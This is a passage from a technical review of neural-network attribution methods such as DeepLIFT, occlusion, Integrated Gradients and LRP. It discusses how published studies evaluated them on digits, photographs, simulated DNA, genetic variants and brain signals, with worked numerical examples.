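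### Thirty-four photographs

Zintgraf and colleagues chose 34 ImageNet photographs at random and printed two maps beside each, one from gradient saliency and one from Prediction Difference Analysis. Both maps explain the correct class, even where the network gave another class a higher score. For one photograph of a scuba diver, the network scored "teapot" above "scuba diver", and the Prediction Difference Analysis map marks the evidence against "scuba diver" in blue.

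The saliency maps can't show such evidence, because they contain only the absolute values of the derivatives. They will also look grainier, because Prediction Difference Analysis averages over overlapping windows, which smooths a map whether or not it is accurate.

The comparison has no numerical score, so it shows that the maps differ but not which is better. A simple test would have been to erase the highest-scoring pixels of each map and see which erasure changed the prediction more.

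### Erasing part of an eight

Shrikumar and colleagues used a test of this kind for DeepLIFT. They trained a convolutional network that correctly classified 99.2% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then used each attribution method to choose which pixels to erase so that the network would classify one digit as another. For instance, erasing the right strokes can turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6.

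Let $R_i^{o}$ be the score of pixel $i$ for the original class and $R_i^{t}$ its score for the target class. The pixels to erase are those with the largest differences

$$D_i = R_i^{o} - R_i^{t}.$$

A pixel that scores 2 for "8" and 1.5 for "3" supports both digits, so its difference is 0.5. The procedure first erases a pixel that scores 1 for "8" and −1 for "3", because its difference is 2. It continues from the largest difference down until it has erased 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, or no positive differences remain.

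The result is the change in the log odds between the two classes. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels:

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{p_o} = S_t - S_o.$$

The test therefore measures how much the target class's score rises relative to the original class's score. If the network were linear, this change would equal the sum of $D_i$ over the erased pixels.

In tests on 1,000 images per original class, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule changed the log odds more than the other backward methods. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well with 5 steps as with 10, so more steps would probably not have helped. Gradient × input performed similarly to Integrated Gradients. Guided Backprop, a variant of gradient saliency, was poor at telling the classes apart. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest this may be because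 it discards negative signals during backpropagation. They report the results as box plots, without a table of averages.

Since Integrated Gradients was no better than gradient × input, Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that saturation is uncommon on these digits. If so, DeepLIFT's advantage here most likely comes mainly from RevealCancel's separate treatment of positive and negative contributions, rather than from handling saturation. The experiment therefore supports RevealCancel more than it supports using a reference input in general.

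The design limits the result in two ways. The procedure stops early if a method gives few pixels a positive difference, so it may erase different numbers of pixels for different methods. It can also only erase ink, since blank pixels are already zero. That suits changing an 8 into a 3, but it doesn't test whether a method assigns importance to a gap that distinguishes one digit from another.

### Testing random groups of pixels

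Ancona and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with a removal method on the same networks. They measured how close each method comes to satisfying Sensitivity-n for different values of $n$.

For one input and one value of $n$, the test works as follows:

1. Choose 100 random groups of $n$ features.
2. Add up the attribution scores in each group.
3. Set the features in each group to zero and record how much the output falls.
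4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 changes. It is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Ancona and colleagues repeated this for $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs from each data set. They used the following networks, which did not need to be especially accurate for the test.

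| Data | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 97.9–98.1% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 98.6–99.1% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 80.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | Inception V3 | 95.9% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Fully connected | 87.3% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | LSTM | 87.3% |

Each digit network had four versions, which used ReLU, hyperbolic tangent, sigmoid or softplus as the nonlinearity. For photographs, a feature was a pixel with all its colour channels. For reviews, a feature was a word, and removing it meant setting the whole vector that represents it to zero.

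The methods compared were gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP's basic rule, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and single-feature occlusion. They did not include RevealCancel, the version of DeepLIFT that had done best on digits.

Occlusion had the highest correlation for very small groups of features, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. On simple networks, the correlation stayed fairly high even for medium-sized groups. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effect of many.

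DeepLIFT's results were very close to those of Integrated Gradients on most networks, and DeepLIFT is faster. The exception was the LSTM, where the version of DeepLIFT tested uses ordinary gradients at the gates. LRP failed with both the softplus and the sigmoid.

On some networks, such as the fully connected one with the hyperbolic tangent, gradient × input was closer to occlusion than the other backward methods, apparently because the derivative at the actual input was close to the average derivative as a single pixel changed. On the fully connected network for film reviews, all the methods gave the same results, with the highest possible correlation for almost every group size. That network was very shallow and behaved almost linearly, so each word contributed to the output regardless of its context.

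### Why the best method depends on the number removed

For groups of one feature, occlusion predicts best by definition. Its score is the change in the output when that feature is set to zero, which is what the test measures.

For larger groups, a small network shows how it can fall behind. Take four features that all equal 1 and a reference of zero:

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) + 0.25\,x_3.$$

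The output is 1.25. Either of the first two features is enough to produce 1 of this, the third adds the other 0.25, and the fourth does nothing. Occlusion gives scores of 0, 0, 0.25 and 0, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. With only four features, we can compute the correlation over every possible group of features instead of a random sample of groups.

| Features removed together | Occlusion | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients |
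|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 0.97 |

DeepLIFT's scores are misleading about single removals because they imply a drop of 0.5 when the output doesn't change. Occlusion's scores don't show that removing the first two features together lowers the output by 1.

Occlusion falls furthest behind RevealCancel when features can replace one another. The gap is much smaller when two features must both be present, as in $\min(x_1, x_2) + 0.25\,x_3$. Occlusion then gives the first two features scores of 1 each, while RevealCancel gives them 0.5 each. For groups of two features, the correlation is 0.69 for occlusion and 0.71 for RevealCancel.

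Ancona and colleagues saw a similar reversal on a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but occlusion did not. An observer might prefer the Integrated Gradients map, since a lack of ink there is a good sign of a zero. To compare the two maps, they set pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. At first, the output changed faster when they followed occlusion's ranking. After about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking had the greater effect, probably because removing any one central pixel mattered little until many were gone.

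Empty space could receive a score only because they set background pixels to −1 and ink to 1, which made zero a grey halfway between. In Shrikumar and colleagues' test, the background was zero, so an empty pixel always scored zero.

### What the correlation leaves out

A high correlation is not evidence of completeness, because the correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged. So does adding the same number to every score, because each group has $n$ members and all the sums rise by the same amount. In the small network above, scores of 1.5, 1.5, 1.25 and 1 would get the same correlations as DeepLIFT's, although they add up to 5.25 and the output changes by only 1.25.

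This also weakens one of Ancona and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that inputs can contain evidence against a class and that the methods can report it correctly, because the correlations were close to 1 for some group sizes. But raising every score by the same amount until none was negative would have given the same correlations. Their handwritten-zero experiment is better evidence, since removing pixels with negative scores raised the output. On Inception V3, they found that the backward methods often gave scores the wrong sign.

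### How good a stand-in is occlusion?

Ancona and colleagues didn't use Prediction Difference Analysis because, they say, it is extremely slow, improves only marginally on a fixed replacement, and works only for images. They give no measurements to support the claim about improvement. The restriction to images holds for the version that samples from surrounding patches, but the original 2008 method can average over the values of any kind of feature.

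Prediction Difference Analysis requires so much computation that it is hard to use, though single-pixel occlusion also requires a lot. Inception V3 usually takes 299 × 299 pixel images, so occluding every pixel requires 89,401 runs per image. Prediction Difference Analysis with a window of $k = 10$, a stride of 1 and ten samples requires 841,000, about nine times as many.

The results for occlusion don't apply to Prediction Difference Analysis, because averaging over windows would lower the correlation this test measures, even in a linear model. In the earlier row of nine pixels, a window of $k = 3$ spread the fifth pixel's score over five pixels. The averaged scores have a correlation of 0.67 with the true contributions. In a linear model, this holds for every group size from 1 to 8, because summing over random groups of pixels preserves the correlation between the individual values. Single-pixel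 occlusion and DeepLIFT would both have a correlation of 1.

Random groups also consist mostly of scattered pixels. If half the pixels of a digit are removed, the chance that a given 3 × 3 square disappears completely is about one in 500, so the test rarely creates the kind of gap that Prediction Difference Analysis measures. A test that removed whole patches and filled them from their surroundings would suit that method better and might put single-pixel occlusion at a disadvantage.

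### Does erasing pixels favour some methods?

The deletion test from the section on window sizes, also called pixel flipping, is a common version of the erasure test. If $x^{(m)}$ is the image after the $m$ highest-scoring pixels have new values, the result is the average output over the first $M$ steps:

$$A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S_c\big(x^{(m)}\big).$$

A low value is good.

A common objection to such a test is that it favours methods that rely on the same kind of erasure. The choice of replacement value can decide which method wins. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$ at the input (3, 2). With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives scores of 3 and 2 and ranks $x_1$ first. With a reference of (2, 0), it gives 1 and 2 and ranks $x_2$ first. Both sets of scores are exact, since each score equals the drop in output when that feature is set to its reference value. If the test replaces features with zeros,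 removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2, so the first ranking wins. If the test uses the values (2, 0), the drops are 1 and 2, and the second ranking wins.

Both 2017 tests erased features by setting them to zero, which was also the baseline the methods used. This made the comparison fair among those methods. Prediction Difference Analysis with conditional sampling would have been at a disadvantage, because it measures the effect of replacing a feature with a plausible value, whereas the tests insert a constant.

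But occlusion can do worse than DeepLIFT even when it uses the same replacement value as the test. In the four-feature network above, occlusion ranks $x_3$ first, and removing it lowers the output from 1.25 to 1. DeepLIFT ranks $x_1$ or $x_2$ first, and removing either one alone has no effect. After two removals, the output is 0.25 with DeepLIFT's order and still 1 with occlusion's. The average output over all four removals is 0.375 for DeepLIFT and at least 0.5 for occlusion. The bias in favour of occlusion is strongest at the first removal, and interactions between features can outweigh it later.

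As with grey patches, the output may also fall regardless of which pixels are missing, because the altered image is unlike the training data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods* raises the same concern about brain signals, because replacing parts of them may disrupt their structure in space and time.

There are several ways to reduce these problems:

- **Erase in both orders.** Ancona and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first and then, in a separate run, the lowest-scoring first. The gap between the two curves cancels any damage that depends only on the number of erased pixels. It doesn't cancel damage that depends on their arrangement, such as the sharp edges of a solid grey block.
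- **Repeat the test with different replacements.** If the ranking of the methods changes, the result concerns the replacement as much as the methods.
- **Include a random order.** Agarwal and Nguyen's random maps did better than occlusion with a grey window on one data set, which would have gone unnoticed without them.
- **Use a network that has learned to handle missing pixels.** Such a network doesn't find the gaps strange. Covert and colleagues used one in their test on digits. But it may rely on evidence that the original network ignored, so a good result may say more about the data than about the network under study.

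### Pixel flipping on a vision transformer

A recent experiment in *Playing the network backward* provides some evidence on the objection, although its main table includes neither DeepLIFT nor occlusion. The experiment tested attribution methods on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, using 565 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. One of the methods, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values by removing random groups of image segments. Like occlusion, it examines the network only by changing the input.

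The table shows pixel flipping over the first 5% and 20% of the flips (lower is better), how much of the attribution fell inside the object's outline, and how often the highest-scoring point fell there. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions. The Routing Game is the paper's own backward method.

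| Method | Pixel flipping, 5% | Pixel flipping, 20% | Attribution inside object | Highest point inside object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.45 | 8.08 | 0.411 | 0.361 |
| SmoothGrad | 8.10 | 7.02 | 0.517 | 0.706 |
| LRP-γ | 7.93 | 6.64 | 0.644 | 0.873 |
| AttnLRP | 7.77 | 6.43 | 0.644 | 0.855 |
| KernelSHAP | 8.29 | 7.50 | 0.565 | 0.961 |
| Routing Game | 8.27 | 7.48 | 0.711 | 0.825 |

KernelSHAP did clearly worse at pixel flipping than the two LRP methods, even though it works by removing parts of the image. Being based on removal evidently doesn't guarantee a method an advantage in a removal test. KernelSHAP also took 6.71 seconds per image, compared with 0.10 for AttnLRP.

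The comparison has limits. KernelSHAP divided each image into 80 segments and gave all the pixels in a segment the same score, so it could not rank pixels within a segment. Every adjustable method in the table used the settings that had best located objects in a separate set of images, and other settings might have done better at pixel flipping. For the Routing Game, settings chosen for pixel flipping improved the 20% result from 7.48 to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP.

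The table also shows that the methods that best located the object were not the best at predicting the effect of removal. KernelSHAP's highest point was inside the object most often, and the Routing Game put the largest share of its attribution there, but AttnLRP was better than both at pixel flipping. A network may use the background, in which case a map confined to the object misses evidence whose removal would change the prediction.

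The paper also tested two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. LRP rules again did best at pixel flipping, but the best version differed between the two networks.

### Replacing the weights instead of the pixels

Another of the paper's experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 includes DeepLIFT and changes the network instead of the input. It replaces the weights of the convolutional and linear layers with random numbers and compares the attribution maps from before and after. If the two maps are similar, much of the original map can't depend on what the network learned.

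The paper measures the similarity between the two maps by the rank correlation of their absolute scores and by the correlation of their edge directions. Values near zero mean the map changed completely.

| Method | VGG-16, ranks | VGG-16, edges | ResNet-50, ranks | ResNet-50, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 |
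| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.340 | 0.224 | 0.351 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 |

DeepLIFT's and Integrated Gradients' maps changed by almost the same amount on VGG-16, while DeepLIFT's changed somewhat more on ResNet-50. Both methods' maps changed less than the plain gradient's. One likely reason is that both methods multiply by the difference-from-reference, which stays the same when the weights change. For example, a pixel that equals its reference scores zero before and after the change.

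A method can pass this check and still predict the effect of removal poorly. On ViT-B/16, the plain gradient had a rank correlation of −0.003, the closest to zero of any method, but it also had the worst pixel-flipping results in the previous table. The check can reveal that part of a map comes from the image alone, but not whether the rest is accurate.

### Agreement between methods on brain signals

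*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods* applied zero-value occlusion and a form of DeepLIFT to the same networks, which detect depression from two-second stretches of brain activity recorded at 19 places on the scalp. The data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people, and the networks' average accuracy was 91%.

The study used DeepSHAP with 40 reference recordings drawn at random from the training data. Its occlusion method set one quarter-second segment of one channel to zero at a time. The other methods were Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and permutation importance, which shuffles a channel's values among recordings. For each method, the study ranked the 19 channels by their average absolute scores.

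It compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of channels that two methods put in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

DeepSHAP's ranking of the 19 channels had a Kendall's τ of between 0.36 and 0.44 with the rankings from the other four methods, including occlusion. If there are no ties, this means that DeepSHAP and each other method put about 70% of channel pairs in the same order, compared with an average of 50% for two random rankings. Integrated Gradients agreed more closely with Grad-CAM (τ = 0.93, or about 96% of pairs) and with permutation importance (τ = 0.89).

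DeepSHAP had low agreement with Integrated Gradients in the brain study, whereas Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT followed Integrated Gradients closely. The choice of references may partly explain the difference. Ancona and colleagues gave both methods the same zero reference, while the brain study used real recordings for DeepSHAP and zeros or random noise for Integrated Gradients. The brain study also applied Integrated Gradients only to recordings that the network had correctly identified as positive, and it doesn't mention this restriction for DeepSHAP. It attributes the low agreement to the methods' different assumptions, but its design can't separate the effect of those assumptions from the effects of the references and the choice of recordings.

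Grad-CAM shows which moments matter but can't properly distinguish the channels, so the study supplemented it with gradient × input. If Grad-CAM's channel ranking came from that supplement, its high agreement with Integrated Gradients (0.93) may be because gradient × input and Integrated Gradients both multiply a gradient by the signal.

These figures don't show which ranking is correct, because the study didn't test how well the scores predict the effect of removing channels. Methods can agree perfectly and still overlook inputs that affect the output. For example, gradient × input and LRP's basic rule each give both inputs a score of zero in the saturated network from the earlier sections, although its output depends on both.

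## Which method finds the right features when the answer is known?

If a map highlights the sky around a balloon, the map may be a poor explanation, or the network may actually rely on the sky. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which is true. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that it is easy to blame the network for an unreasonable map when there is no known answer. They think this is one reason few people had noticed the faults of several popular methods. More comparisons on ordinary data may not help, since Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful to the network.

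Researchers build tests in which the right features are known. Some researchers plant a feature in the training data and check whether a method finds it. Others alter the network so that certain inputs cannot affect the output, or so that the correct attribution map must change.

Planting a feature determines what is predictive in the data but not what the network learns. Suppose a researcher plants two features that always occur together, and the network learns to use only one. A correct method then gives the other a score of zero, and the test counts this as a miss.

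### Two motifs in simulated DNA

Proteins that regulate genes bind to short patterns of DNA letters called motifs. Biologists usually don't know all the motifs in a real sequence, so *inMOTIFin*, a paper on simulation software, recommends also testing on artificial sequences.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on random 200-letter sequences with inserted motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. A motif could occur up to three times in a sequence. A network with two convolutional layers, an averaging layer and one fully connected layer learned to predict whether a sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both.

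Shrikumar and colleagues located the five best matches to each motif in every test sequence and added up the attribution scores of the letters in each match. TAL1 matches should score high for the TAL1 question and low for the GATA1 question. For the question about both motifs, each motif should score high, and higher when the other is present. Stronger matches should score higher than weaker ones.

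| Method | Faults |
|---|---|
| Guided Backprop × input | Credited TAL1 for the GATA1 question; scored a motif no higher when the other was present; overrated weak matches |
| Gradient × input | Sometimes missed TAL1 for the question about both; overrated weak matches |
| Integrated Gradients | Sometimes missed TAL1 for the question about both |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale throughout | Sometimes missed TAL1 for the question about both |
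| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel throughout | More noise than the mixed version |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer | None of the above |

A miss was a strong TAL1 match with a total score of zero or less in a sequence that contained both motifs. The minimum network from the earlier sections may explain these misses. Like that network, a network that detects both motifs needs two signals at once. Rescale and Integrated Gradients can assign the whole contribution to one signal, whereas RevealCancel splits it between them.

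RevealCancel can assign importance to sequences that resemble a motif by chance, even when those sequences don't activate a neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues think this caused the extra noise when they used RevealCancel in the convolutional layers. One sequence happened to contain CAGTTG, which differs by one letter from the TAL1 pattern CAGATG. Gradient × input can also overrate such a partial match, because its scores jump when a neuron becomes active.

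The experiment supports the mixed rules for networks in which early layers detect patterns and later layers combine them. It compares only backward methods, so it doesn't test occlusion or Prediction Difference Analysis. Two motifs in random letters are also much simpler than a real regulatory sequence. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* mentions this experiment when it warns that synthetic data may not represent real tasks.

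*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) repeated the DNA task but compared the scores with Shapley values instead of the planted motifs. It estimated these values for 50 sequences by random sampling, with about 800,000 iterations per sequence. Among the backward methods, the mixed DeepLIFT rules again came closest to the Shapley values. Only other sampling methods and the paper's own approximation of Shapley values came closer. This is weaker evidence that DeepLIFT finds the right motifs, because RevealCancel also approximates Shapley values, so the comparison favours it.

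### Changing one letter at a time

The usual form of occlusion in genomics is in-silico mutagenesis, which means introducing mutations on a computer. It replaces one letter of the sequence with each of the three others and runs the network again. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* defines a letter's score as the largest resulting fall in the output:

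$$R_i = \max_{b \neq x_i}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ with letter } b \text{ at position } i)\big].$$

Its sequences have 145 letters, so each needs 435 runs besides the original one. A sequence of 200 letters, as in the simulation, would need 600.

Other studies summarise the three results differently. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* describes the score as the maximal change, which could also be a rise. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) subtracts the average over all the letters at a position. The choice can matter as much as the difference between in-silico mutagenesis and DeepLIFT. The earlier neuron with weights of 5, 5, 5 and 7 for A, C, G and T shows this:

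| Score | Sequence has an A | Sequence has a T |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in the output | 0 | 2 |
| Largest change in either direction | 2 | 2 |
| Output minus the average over four letters | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| DeepLIFT, after subtracting the mean weight | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Scoring letters by the largest change in activation, in either direction, makes A and T look equally important, although only T activates the neuron more than the other letters do. With the average subtracted, in-silico mutagenesis gives exactly the same scores as DeepLIFT. Prediction Difference Analysis with a window of one letter would weight the four letters by their frequency. If the frequencies of A, C, G and T are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, its activation differences would be −0.6 for A and 1.4 for T, the same as DeepLIFT's scores when the reference contains those frequencies.

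The scores differ when the network is nonlinear. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is enough for a positive answer, mutating a letter in one copy barely changes the output, so in-silico mutagenesis may miss both. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences* lists this as a drawback of the method. In the DNA simulation, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel divided the score among the copies of a motif.

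In-silico mutagenesis could have an advantage on the question about both motifs. If the network needs both, breaking either one lowers the output, so neither would get the zero score that Rescale sometimes gave TAL1. A test of both methods might therefore favour either, depending on how many sequences contained repeated motifs, so it would have to report the results for single and repeated motifs separately.

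Removing a longer stretch helps only if the window covers every copy of the motif. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a tool for finding protein binding sites in plant DNA, uses DeepLIFT alongside occlusion that blanks out a ten-letter window and moves it one letter at a time. This window can remove a whole short motif but not two copies on opposite sides of the sequence.

Maps can also differ because the methods use different comparison values. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* computed DeepLIFT scores against ten shuffled sequences, Integrated Gradients against an all-zero input, and in-silico mutagenesis against single-letter changes.

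Researchers can also use real DNA in which biologists already know what to look for. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (2022) tested seven methods, including DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, on the relatively well-documented sites where cells begin to translate a gene into a protein. Real sequences avoid the artificial simplicity of planted motifs, but the network may rely on other signals that biologists haven't described, and a method that correctly reports them would score lower.

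### Four hundred planted variants

In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) planted features in a much larger data set. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants, using data from about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a medical research database. A variant is a position where people's DNA differs, and each person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of its rarer form.

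They added 400 artificial variants, 100 of each of four types:

- **Additive:** each copy has about the same effect.
- **Dominant:** one copy has the full effect.
- **Recessive:** only two copies have an effect.
- **Epistatic:** the variants come in 50 pairs and matter only in combination.

The study averaged each variant's absolute attribution scores over about 33,000 participants. Recall is the fraction of planted variants that ranked in the top 1% of all variants. To estimate precision, the study trained another network with a decoy for every real variant, made by shuffling the real variant's values among the participants. If a method ranks many decoys highly, many of its highly ranked real variants are probably irrelevant too. The study ran DeepLIFT in Captum, which has only the Rescale rule.

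| Method | Additive recall | Dominant recall | Recessive recall | Epistatic recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
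| Linear test of each variant | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

Plain gradients did far better than DeepLIFT at finding dominant variants. The difference disappeared when Reynolds and Pan added SmoothGrad. They credit SmoothGrad with reducing noise and the effect of sharp gradients.

The reference input may explain much of this result. Reynolds and Pan set every variant in the reference to its most common value. Only 10–14% of people carried a given planted dominant variant, and everyone else had the same value as the reference. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give the variant a score of zero for everyone else, which lowers its average. Gradient saliency avoids this effect, and SmoothGrad's noise moves the input away from the reference. Repeating the test with other references would show how much of DeepLIFT's low recall comes from this effect.

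The low recall for recessive and epistatic variants is harder to interpret. Reynolds and Pan built these variants to correlate with height, but the network may have learned only some of them. If its predictions don't depend on a pair of these variants, a low score for that pair is correct. Separately measuring how much the variants change the network's predictions would show whether the network failed to learn them or the explanation method failed to detect them.

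The study didn't include occlusion. Removing about 553,000 variants one at a time for 33,000 participants would take some 18 billion runs, compared with about 100,000 passes for DeepLIFT. Single-variant occlusion would also have the same reference problem if it replaced each variant with its most common value.

### Grids with disconnected images

Another kind of test controls which parts of the input the network can use. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested attribution methods on grids of four photographs. The work extended their 2022 study, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, to more networks and to LRP. The main experiments used VGG19 and ResNet-152, with photographs that these networks had classified with at least 99% confidence.

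For each grid, a method explains the class of one photograph. Its result is the share of all positive scores that falls inside that photograph:

$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive scores inside photograph } i}{\text{positive scores in the whole grid}}.$$

A perfect map gets 1, and a map with equal scores everywhere gets 0.25. Rao and colleagues generated 2,000 maps per method in each of three settings:

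- **GridPG** gives the whole grid to the network, so every photograph can affect every class score.
- **DiFull** processes each photograph separately and gives it its own classification layer. The other photographs provably cannot affect its class score.
- **DiPart** keeps the separate classification layers but lets some information cross the borders between photographs.

In DiFull and DiPart, two opposite corners contain photographs of the same class. A method that highlights everything typical of the class will highlight both, although only one can affect the output being explained.

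Rao and colleagues occluded the input with windows 16 pixels wide, using a stride of 8 pixels. On a grid 448 pixels wide, this gives 55 window positions along each axis, only one of which crosses the border between two photographs. Occlusion did well in DiFull because hiding a disconnected photograph leaves the output unchanged. It did slightly worse when they occluded the activations of later layers, where the windows that cross a border take up more of the map.

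Gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were also nearly perfect in DiFull, because every gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Grad-CAM did worse because it averages the gradients over the whole layer, so it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, did poorly because pixels in a disconnected photograph get credit whenever they share a mask with important ones.

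In GridPG, the gradient methods did badly at the input layer and spread positive scores over the whole grid. Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps greatly improved the result, which suggests that part of the problem is noise with alternating signs. Suppose two pixels in the target photograph score 3 and −1, and two pixels in another score 2 and −2. The target has 60% of the positive points (3 of 5). Averaging within each photograph gives the target's pixels 1 each and the others 0, so the target's share rises to 100%. Prediction Difference Analysis also averages over neighbouring pixels, so a grid test could favour it for the same reason.

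A low score in GridPG doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method is at fault. One grid contained two breeds of dog in opposite corners, and occlusion highlighted both when explaining one of them. The network may have used features of the second dog as evidence for the first. In DiFull, the network could not do this, and occlusion no longer highlighted the second dog. DiFull can therefore prove that a method is wrong, but only for a network with an unusual structure. It also can't show whether a method finds the right pixels within the correct photograph.

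Rao and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT. With the Rescale rule, it should give disconnected photographs a score of zero, because every path from them to the output contains a weight of zero. This depends on how the network is built, however. Rao and colleagues point out that LRP could pass relevance to a disconnected region in a different network that computes the same function, and the same can happen with DeepLIFT. The previous sections' two networks with equal outputs provide an example. If we subtract one from the other, the result is always zero:

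$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 + x_2 - 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)\big).$$

Neither input affects $y$, so both should score zero. Yet with the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), Rescale gives $\tfrac12 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac16$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$ for $x_2$. These scores add up to zero, as completeness requires, but neither is zero. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients give zero for both inputs. A trained network is unlikely to contain such an exact cancellation, but partial cancellations could cause smaller errors.

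### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the test that the previous section described for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The known answer in this test is that the attribution map has to change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

Sixt and colleagues applied the test to methods that replace the ordinary gradient with a modified backward rule. Using 200 images, they randomised the layers of a small network and the same two large ones, from the last layer to the first. DeepLIFT was the only one of these methods to pass. The maps from several LRP variants, Guided Backprop and other methods hardly changed, even when convolutional layers were randomised.

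These methods also failed a related test that compared the maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class. Their two maps were almost identical, with a structural similarity close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods, including DeepLIFT. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one LRP variant produced nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

The cause lies in the way some modified rules treat signs. A backward pass multiplies a list of scores by one matrix per layer. If a rule uses only positive contributions, none of the matrices has a negative entry, and their product turns different starting lists in the same direction. The matrix

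$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

shows how quickly this happens. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) could stand for two different classes. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, is 0 at the start.

| Multiplications by $A$ | First list | Second list | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
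| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After enough layers, the class can change only the overall size or sign of the map. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product of the layers' matrices converges under fairly general conditions. They confirmed this by sending random vectors backwards through the networks and measuring how closely they aligned.

They attribute DeepLIFT's success to its rule for linear layers, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. Their description allows either Rescale or RevealCancel at the ReLUs, and both use this linear-layer rule, so the result doesn't favour either one. With Rescale, DeepLIFT passes scores back through the original weights without changing their signs, as the ordinary gradient does.

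Occlusion computes every score by running the complete network, so the last layer always has an influence. It has no backward rule that could converge. Sixt and colleagues list it among the methods that cannot have this problem, though they didn't include it in their measurements.

Later work disputes what the test reveals. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the version of the test that starts from the last layer. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the maps from modified backward methods represent the information a network takes from the input, rather than scores for individual features. On this account, the maps should stay stable when the weights are randomised, because randomising doesn't disrupt the process that produces them. It would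 still be a mistake to read such a map as a set of attribution scores.

Even a method that ignored the network and drew random scores every time would pass the test, because its maps before and after would be completely different.
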